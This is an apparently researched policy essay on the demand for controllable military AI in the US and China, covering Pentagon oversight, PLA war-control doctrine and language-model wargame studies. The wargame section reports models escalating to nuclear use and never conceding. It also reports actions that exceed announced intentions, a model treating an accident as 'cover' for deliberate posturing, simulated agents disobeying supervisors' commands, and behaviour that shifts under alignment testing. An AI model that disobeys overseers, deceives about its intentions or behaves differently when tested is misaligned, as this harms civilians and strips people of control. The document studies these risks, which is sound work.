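The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at whether the department follows its own guidelines. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the department's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to put the 2020 principles into practice. The programme's official rationale is that people adopt AI faster if they trust it, so the department at least used to think that making AI safe would speed up its adoption.

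GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Most had taken at least the first steps towards following the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in real operations.

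Ten projects is a small sample, given that the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. The guidelines are a memo, which carries less force than a department instruction, and a project whose requirements leave them out might still produce a fully controllable system. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a military that doesn't monitor its systems will struggle to find out what they did.

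By February 2026 the office that runs the department's programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing the audit, reports that the council that coordinates the work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify the council's role and address the staffing problem, but it hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

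The cuts to independent testing are probably more serious. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have passed sufficiently realistic tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

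The armed services still run their own tests, and Congress may reject the cut. But the services want the weapons they test, which is why Congress created an independent testing office in the 1980s. Testing policy had weaknesses even without the cut. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier GAO finding that department policies lacked specific steps for applying the best testing methods.

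Meanwhile the department has been reorganising to buy and use drones faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who answers directly to senior leadership. In November he issued guidance to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many such weapons are already exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them.

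The largest change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Its mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones it loses.

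That goal suits a long war of attrition more than careful bargaining. Still, a single command could make drones easier to control, for instance by giving every unit the same training and the same procedures for stopping an attack. The command needs approval from Congress, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

### Congress tries to write the rules into law

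The Senate Armed Services Committee, by contrast, wants tighter control of military AI, though it also supports more autonomy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year, finished in June 2026. In the draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons and proposes a separate robotics command. The draft would also write the senior review into law and specify what human judgment requires.

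The draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to keep records of how it chose its targets and give people enough data to monitor it. The department would also have to record failures and near misses in a central database. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

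These provisions would fill the two main gaps in the existing texts. A person could end an operation even when the machine is working as intended, and a government would have the records of target selection it needs to explain an accident to a suspicious rival. The draft doesn't settle how a person could stop a weapon whose link the enemy has jammed. It also relies heavily on the independent testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut.

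The text came mainly from Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In July 2026 it was still a committee draft. To become law it has to pass the full Senate, survive negotiations with the House and get the president's signature. Congress usually finishes the defence act in December, and negotiators often change or drop provisions. Even if these provisions survive, they tell us more about what legislators want from the armed forces than about what the armed forces would choose to pay for.

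### Was the demand for control only verbal?

A sceptic could argue that the American demand for control was only ever rhetoric. The Pentagon left "human judgment" undefined for more than a decade, exempted the weapons it most wanted to use quickly, and left most of its Responsible AI posts empty. Once its leaders decided they were in a race with China, they described testing as an obstacle. If controllable AI were valuable for fighting limited wars, one would expect the Pentagon to protect the people who test it.

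A more generous view is that the department has sped up buying without giving up control over use. Directive 3000.09 survived a change of administration, and Trump ordered it updated rather than abolished. Most of the AI that Hegseth wants within 30 days is office and planning software, not weapons. Commanders also decide how to use what they receive, and an officer who distrusts a new drone can keep it in a supervised mode. Lushenko's results only partly support this, since the officers he surveyed were willing to back battlefield systems they didn't trust.

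The evidence fits only a narrower version of the sceptic's complaint. The administration is funding some kinds of control and economising on others.

The US government cares most about keeping companies and enemies from interfering with its military systems, and is prepared to lose suppliers over it. It cares much less about independent proof that a weapon's effects are predictable. Recall falls in between, since Trump's definition of controllability seems to include it but no public rule clearly requires it for weapons after launch. A government that mainly wanted to calibrate force would probably have chosen different priorities, because coercion depends heavily on predictable effects and on being able to stop. The American priorities look more like an effort to protect the chain of command.

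Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war supports the same conclusion. If the coercion argument is right, a government should relax its control as a war becomes less limited. But Hegseth asked for wartime risk-taking regardless of whether the next conflict is a struggle for survival or a small dispute over a reef.

The department publishes little about its senior reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons it has rejected, delayed or sent back for changes. Congress now receives notices about waivers, which may help. But if the notices stay rare while the number of autonomous weapons grows, that could mean either that officials are reviewing the weapons properly or that most of the weapons qualify for an exemption.

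## Does China's doctrine of controlling war create the same demand?

American rules offer little explanation of why a government might want to stop a weapon that is working properly. Chinese military writing comes closer to that question because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has an official concept of "war control". The PLA's 2007 encyclopedia defines this as the monitoring and limiting of a war's outbreak, scale, intensity and consequences by the people who direct strategy. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett, 2016) traces the idea through about two dozen Chinese texts. The concept rests on a 1985 judgment by Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, that the age of total war was over. China would prepare instead for "local wars", in which controlled force serves a limited goal.

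PLA academics began to study war control methodically around 1999. In 2005 analysts at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body, recommended building a Chinese theory on the "reasonable points" of Western scholarship. The PLA's thinking therefore comes partly from Western limited-war theory and does not independently confirm it.

The motive differs, though. Laird (2017), in *War Control*, concludes that Chinese strategists fear uncontrolled war mainly because it could wreck the economy, cause unrest and threaten the Communist Party's legitimacy, and that they worry less about nuclear escalation. If he is right, China has a reason to limit even a war against a weak neighbour that can't retaliate, since a long war could still drive away trade and investment.

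### Control that includes escalation

War control applies in peacetime, crisis and war. In peacetime it includes arms control and war planning. In a crisis, the armed forces should try to prevent war and prepare to win it. Once fighting starts, commanders should limit the war's aims, targets, methods, area and duration. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an Academy of Military Science textbook, adds under the heading of "effective control" that leaders should coordinate military action with political, economic, cultural and diplomatic measures.

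Controlling a war, in the Chinese sense, can include deliberately escalating it. Kaufman and Hartnett explain that a government has control as long as events don't become faster or more violent than it can turn to its advantage. Some PLA authors recommend limited strikes before a war to deter an opponent, and others think limited action can "clarify the situation" or persuade the other side to back off.

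*Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), from a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, says that risk and opportunity are connected in a crisis. The danger lets each side show its limits, learn the other's and reach a compromise, as in Cuba in 1962. The chapter warns that crises involving brinkmanship often carry a large risk of getting out of hand. But it says politics basically decides whether a crisis is controllable, because the parties can always find a balance of interests by bargaining.

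Opponents would struggle to tell what a commander who followed all this advice intended. Suppose China fires one missile at an uninhabited islet as a warning. PLA doctrine also tells commanders to "seize the initiative" at the start of a war by attacking quickly and decisively, so an opponent who has studied it may mistake the warning for the start of a larger attack. Better missile guidance wouldn't prevent this, since the missile hit its intended target. Kaufman and Hartnett found no discussion of how other countries might perceive such actions.

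Researchers disagree about whether PLA authors think about unintended escalation. Kaufman and Hartnett found a growing awareness of it, while Laird found none a year later. Laird doesn't read Chinese and did a narrower study, so Kaufman and Hartnett are probably more reliable. But even they found no PLA authors asking whether the PLA's own operating principles could cause unintended escalation.

### Technology as a source of control

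Many PLA authors expected information technology to give people more control over war, whereas Schelling worried that computers would reduce it. In 2014 Lieutenant General Wang Xixin, deputy commander of the Shenyang military region, gave three reasons to expect more control: better surveillance prevents wars that start from misjudgment, precise weapons do less accidental damage, and "soft kill" methods make war less violent.

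Other passages in this literature are less optimistic about controlling war. Three officers at an army academy wrote in 2010 that uncertainty seemed to be growing because wars now involved more forces and more complex battlefields. The 2013 textbook warned that fast operations could go beyond their political aims. PLA authors generally took these problems as a reason to improve control, and didn't suggest that China should be more reluctant to fight such wars.

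Kaufman's *Planning for Escalation* describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. They hope to use quantitative methods to forecast how a crisis will unfold and to eliminate human error. Such a planner might accept a known 10 percent chance of escalation but refuse one that could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

That should create strong demand for well-tested weapons. It could also create demand for software that displays "10 percent" when nobody knows the true figure. War control gives the PLA a reason to want almost any kind of AI, but it gives the PLA a reason to insist on controllable AI only if its officers can tell when a confident forecast is unreliable.

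### Chinese experts who expect to lose control

Many Chinese specialists doubt that AI will make wars easier to control. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, mostly by people in the PLA or the defence industry. In almost every article that discussed AI and escalation, the writers expected AI to make escalation harder to control.

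The authors describe several ways this could happen. Operations may move too fast for anyone to step in, particularly if commanders have delegated decisions to machines. Complex systems may behave in ways nobody can explain, which makes miscalculation more likely. Autonomous weapons may do things their operators didn't intend, and AI-driven cyber operations may turn a conflict between networks into a wider one. Governments racing one another may field systems before testing them properly. Some also worry that unexpected behaviour could make nuclear command systems less reliable and lead to an accidental nuclear war.

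Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports a related argument by Chinese analysts. If neither side can work out how the other's AI reaches decisions, neither can predict what that AI will do in a crisis. Limits would then be hard to recognise even if every system worked.

Bresnick points out that these articles contradict the older view that China can manage a crisis and benefit from it. But they aren't official guidance, and in 2024 he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach. Nor had Beijing acted as if it feared losing control. It cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it ignored calls from the American defence secretary during the spy balloon incident of 2023. The two militaries resumed contact late that year. Refusing contact makes sense mainly for a government that is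 confident it can manage the crisis or thinks the other side's worry is useful.

A newer survey found much less concern. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked publications, dated January 2024 to July 2025. Many were about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The articles contained little about escalation or AI acting outside human control.

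The two findings are partly compatible, because Bresnick found near-unanimity only among the articles that raised escalation, while Wang and colleagues looked at what PLA authors write about in general. Opinion may also have shifted, or editors may have become less willing to print doubts. Either way, escalation seems to worry some specialists a great deal without being one of the PLA's main subjects.

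### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA writes far more about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI processes information, supports command and helps operate weapons. This is the third stage of its modernisation plan, after machinery and digital networks. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the armed forces, mentioned it three times at the 2022 Party congress.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, printed in 2023. He found that 132 of them, or 36 percent, dealt with intelligentisation. Forty discussed military decision-making and 27 discussed uncrewed weapons.

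Some authors expect AI to take over command in three steps. It first answers a commander's questions, for instance about similar past battles, then drafts whole operational plans from the commander's guidance, and finally dominates decisions from planning through combat. One argument for this is that AI outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and so may soon surpass most commanders. The argument is weak because exam questions have known answers and an exam involves no enemy using deception or jamming.

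The same newspaper printed warnings about weapons that disobey their operators, unintended first strikes, and operations that move too fast for political leaders. Some authors wanted to keep a human in the loop. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well. It proceeds anyway because its theorists think first-class armies design new forms of war while second-class armies respond to them. One article compares the problems of conventional war to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which stopped mattering once cars arrived. The comparison doesn't fit the problem of control well, because faster weapons make it harder to intervene in time.

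Other Chinese experts are more specific about what is missing. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, 36 of them by authors in the PLA or the defence industry. These experts complained of, among other things, poor military data, a lack of high-end sensors, weak network security, communications that might fail in heavy fighting, and inadequate standards and testing.

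Most of these problems affect whether a commander can predict, recall and protect a weapon. The authors feared escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly troops, but also that untrustworthy AI would fight badly. An officer with no interest in bargaining would still want these faults fixed. The list is several years old and may be incomplete, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness.

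### Would the Party trust a machine more than a general?

The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and one of its main duties is to keep the Party in power. That duty creates a demand for control that coercion theory doesn't predict. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded a group army based near Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in the capital. The Party found other officers to lead his troops, and a military court sent him to prison.

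The Party has several safeguards against disobedient officers. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and the "chairman responsibility system" gives the final word to Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), only he has the authority to order a nuclear launch.

This distrust could make AI command attractive. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI-supported command to bypass disloyal ones. The Party had expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission, earlier in the month her chapter appeared.

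The PLA is seeking such tools. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. They report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, and note that such software can also centralise command. But the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, and its officers' inexperience would explain the requests just as well as doubts about their loyalty.

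AI Frontiers draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the chairman's authority. It argues that Chinese leaders want to direct operations from Beijing, so they want machines that follow orders and are unlikely to let those machines make the important decisions.

Both views can be right, because a leader who distrusts his generals can use software to see more and to bypass them when sending orders, without letting the software decide anything. He would be more wary of a weapon that chooses its own targets beyond his reach, because it would be a little like an independent-minded general. The Party's interest therefore probably favours AI that moves decisions up to Beijing over AI that moves them out to the battlefield.

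However, central command depends on communications, which an enemy will attack, just as the PLA plans to attack an enemy's. When the link to Beijing fails, an officer or a machine on the spot has to decide. Most armies would rely on a trusted officer, but a leader who trusts few of his officers might prefer a machine with strict operating limits. His desire for control would then lead him to field more autonomous weapons.

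Software also raises new questions of loyalty. A few disloyal engineers among those who train and maintain the model might do as much harm as a disloyal general. Some of its data would come from officers the Party distrusts, who may overstate how well their exercises went. Nouwens lists political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of trustworthy data among the obstacles to AI command. PLA researchers themselves expect AI command only in the distant future.

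Party control requires obedience, security against takeover and a record of who ordered what, but not effects that a foreign government can interpret. If a swarm of drones does exactly what Xi ordered, the Party has what it needs, even if the opponent mistakes the swarm for the start of an invasion. The Party's demand for control also shouldn't fall as a war grows, since a regime fighting for survival has the most to fear from its own army. If the PLA kept tight central control deep into an all-out war, that fear would explain it better than a wish to bargain.

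### What China says and what it buys

In public, China presents itself as the careful side. In 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI. The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reports that he called for "human primacy", said that AI weapons should always be under human control, and warned of a future like *The Terminator*. But criticising a rival is easy, and he doesn't seem to have announced any new limit on the PLA's own systems.

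China's formal position on autonomous weapons is also narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone with an off switch would probably count as acceptable, even if jamming could disable the switch.

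Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* describes a commentary that the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. It said that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. This doesn't contradict the message for foreigners, since a military can adopt AI quickly and still keep people in charge, but the commentary, which was meant for soldiers, emphasized speed rather than restraint.

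Purchase requests are better evidence than either, though they show what the PLA is looking for, not what it has. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests prototypes. According to AI Frontiers, none of the 9,000 requests involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This fits China's pledge to leave such decisions to humans, but the PLA would be unlikely to advertise such a project to commercial suppliers, and the collection contains no classified documents.

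It is harder to establish what the PLA has put into service. Yuan describes robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cites a study reporting that China has deployed sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity. These examples don't show how far an operator can limit or stop a system. Nouwens thinks outsiders can't accurately measure how much AI the PLA has integrated, and suggests watching China's civilian decision-making software for clues about AI-supported command. That software would indicate what the PLA could build, but not how long its leaders would be willing to wait for testing.

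## Can current AI systems deliver calibrated force?

A government willing to wait and pay for controllable AI may still not get it, because engineers may not yet know how to build it. Limited war and coercion need advice that stays the same unless the facts change, and weapons that attack only what their owners chose. Outsiders know much more about the advice than about the weapons. Anyone can test a commercial language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in an invented crisis and tally its recommendations, but armed forces keep most of their weapons tests secret.

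### Language models in an invented nuclear crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

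Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Each player also announced an intention, which didn't have to match its action. Occasionally the game replaced a player's action with a more violent one and told only that player, so the rival couldn't know whether the escalation was deliberate.

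| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, by choice |

The win columns leave out games that a model played against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of all games.

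Deadlines reversed GPT-5.2's results. In open-ended games it was so restrained that its rivals came to ignore it, and it lost every time. When the game had a fixed last turn, it escalated sharply as defeat approached and won most of its games. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would probably have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

This is worrying for coercion because, as Schelling pointed out, a coercive demand needs a deadline. But Payne's games ended at the deadline and whoever was behind lost, whereas a real government can usually extend an ultimatum. Payne also wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, including one about regime survival and one about fear of a first strike, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

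The models could choose from eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but they never used any of them. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. When a model took a nuclear action, its rival de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Coercion can't work on an opponent that never yields, however carefully the coercer calibrates its force. Two governments that relied on advisers like these might get good advice on applying pressure but wouldn't be told when to settle.

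The announced intentions also did not reliably predict actions. Claude did what it said 84 percent of the time at low levels of violence, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. The game rewarded this, and Claude won more often than either rival. A government trying to keep a war small would want its actions to match its announcements, because its opponent has to be able to recognise its limits.

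The two accidents that took GPT-5.2 to all-out war illustrate why a coercer needs a margin for error. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other. Both choices were meant to stop just short of all-out war, but random errors escalated them to it. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that the error "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government advised by such a model would struggle to convince a rival that its real accidents were accidental.

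Payne's games covered nuclear strategy, but limited wars mostly involve ordinary targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and recorded what they attacked. All three sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9 times, so the choice of supplier made a large difference. The average score for civilian harm also rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Some of that increase may reflect a worsening crisis, but a government fighting a limited war would want ministers to decide whether to tolerate more civilian deaths.

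### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions far more often in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which supplies planning software to the American military. Their experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

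In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models were much more restrained than those in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, which suggests that the setting greatly affects the results.

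The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. If a model gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time on every question, all five runs would give that answer $0.85^5 = 44$ percent of the time, so 43 percent doesn't necessarily mean the models were answering at random. But the disagreement was concentrated in the harder questions. On about a third of them, no answer appeared in more than three of the five runs. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

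If a defence minister's staff ask a model twice how to respond to a blockade, it may recommend a conventional threat the first time and a nuclear one the second, even though the situation hasn't changed. The minister can hardly use advice this inconsistent to choose a level of force that will produce a particular effect.

The staff could reduce this problem by asking the same question 50 times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. They could also choose a less random setting for the model, since Jensen and colleagues left a fair amount of randomness in. Neither step would make the advice wise. Gemini gave the same answer in all five runs on 72 percent of questions, more than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

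The country being advised affected the rate of nuclear answers more than any wording that raised the pressure. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The gap between countries isn't necessarily bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. Of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

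### What these tests leave out

All the crises were invented, and the models had to choose from a list of responses. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" on a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all topics, models that rejected the list mostly combined options or added conditions, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure. Someone practicing coercion would probably do the same, so the fixed list left out some of the answers most relevant to calibrated force.

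Neither study compared the models with human players, and neither did *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models played 3,604 games about sovereignty over Greenland. People may also refuse to surrender in a wargame, because nobody dies and losing is embarrassing.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to do so from strategists' writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on sounding willing.

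League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, suspect that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they describe a simulated border crisis in which AI players set their own aims and could make any move they liked. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the goals or the freedom to invent moves explains why their results differed from Payne's. Payne's instructions did push some players towards boldness by describing one leader as unpredictable and telling one side that its opportunity might not come again.

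If League and Dawson are right, the models are less aggressive by nature than the headlines suggest. A military still has reason for concern, because armed forces exist to pursue objectives, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly normal goal for a government. A careful commander would add limits to that request. In Payne's study, however, the models played heads of state with nobody above them to set limits, and the benchmark asked only for a recommendation. Both studies therefore measured models' inclinations, but calibrated force depends more on whether models follow instructions.

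The available evidence on whether AI systems obey commands isn't encouraging. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in which some simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The paper adds that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic decision to escalate.

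Developers have since replaced most of these models, and public tests of the newest ones are scarce. The most recent, an informal test called *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the people living near the battery were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it came from one short scenario, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it. A government that switched from one version to another could therefore unintentionally change the advice it receives on whom to bomb.

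Test conditions can also affect results in unexpected ways. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that good behaviour in a safety test may not carry over to real use.

No public study has tested a system that a military uses, with its own instructions, documents and software. Such a system may behave better or worse than the commercial model inside it. The games also don't show what happens when a tired official reads the advice. Slovic and Lin (2026) worry in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify human blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

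Tests can reveal a model's faults even if they can't prove that it is safe. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that nobody should use wargames run with language models to guide planning or policy without an argument for their safety that outsiders can check. That standard seems right for advice on how far to escalate, but it is probably too strict for a model that suggests ideas for experienced planners to critique.

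### Weapons in unfamiliar conditions

Most autonomous weapons have a narrower job than a strategic adviser, such as finding a tank and hitting it. They usually do this with image-recognition software trained on thousands of examples, and it can fail badly on things that don't resemble them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

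Training the software on more kinds of terrain helps, but testing can undo some of the benefit. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well on a test range in Europe, they may make it worse in East Asia, even if its original training covered both regions.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe an armed system on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. This mistake is particularly bad for a coercer because warning shots are about the simplest form of calibrated force. A machine that can't recognise them could start a battle when the other side was showing restraint.

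An enemy will also try to create unfamiliar conditions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) about engineers who spent six days training a detection system on a group of Marines. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach the system undetected. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

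An enemy who understands a system may do more damage by tricking it into attacking the wrong target than by making it miss, which only wastes an opportunity. If he can make a fishing boat look like a missile boat, he can get the other side to kill civilians on camera.

Complicated software also fails in ways that its designers didn't imagine. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration on an automated defence against nuclear missiles. The political scientist Jon Lindsay retells his objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Parnas thought nobody could foresee all the ways the system's parts would interact, or write reliable software when the enemy could change weapons and decoys on the day of battle. Military software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90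 minutes would be too short for such repairs, and so would a single strike meant as a warning, but a long campaign would leave time for them.

Two sides' systems can also interact badly even when neither has a fault. Suppose two navies program their patrol drones to answer any use of force with 20 percent more than they received. Each rule sounds moderate, and each drone passes its own navy's tests. But after ten responses, the force is about six times its original level ($1.2^{10}$). Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other's prices until a book on the genetics of flies was listed at more than $23 million. Neither navy can rule this out by testing alone, because it doesn't have the other's software.

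### Three thousand trials

American rules require realistic testing, but they don't say how much would be enough. Suppose a military wants to be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure would be $0.999^n$. The military needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

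$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

It therefore needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. If the weapon fails once, the number rises to about 4,700. At a hypothetical $50,000 per trial, 3,000 trials would cost about $150 million.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent isn't particularly low, since it leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one wrong target over a campaign of 100 strikes. To reduce that chance to about 1 percent, a military would need a failure rate of 0.01 percent and about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate it.

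The trials also have to resemble the war. Suppose the weapon passes its 3,000 trials and really does fail only 0.1 percent of the time in the conditions its engineers tested. The enemy then introduces a new decoy, which turns up in a tenth of encounters and fools the weapon one time in five. The overall failure rate becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 2.1\%,$$

about 21 times the rate that the tests seemed to guarantee. More trials of the old kind wouldn't have revealed this.

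Updates cause a similar problem, because test results apply only to the version tested. A military that installed a new model every month and wanted the same assurance each time would need about 100 successful trials a day. Simulation makes that many trials feasible, but someone then has to show that the simulation resembles the battlefield, where the enemy may act in ways its designers didn't expect.

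In practice, engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by inspecting designs, testing parts separately and concentrating on the cases most likely to cause trouble. But the size of that reduction is hard to calculate for software whose workings nobody fully understands.

### How AI could increase control

People would not necessarily do better. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be judged against human players, and the human record is poor. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A program that checked the crew's reports against the ship's data might have prevented the attack.

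Kathleen Hicks, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense quoted by Drinkall, said that AI can make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate. Better identification should reduce accidental escalation. Better guidance narrows the spread of a strike's effects, which made a large difference in the ten-strike campaign described earlier. However, drones running the same software may still make the same errors.

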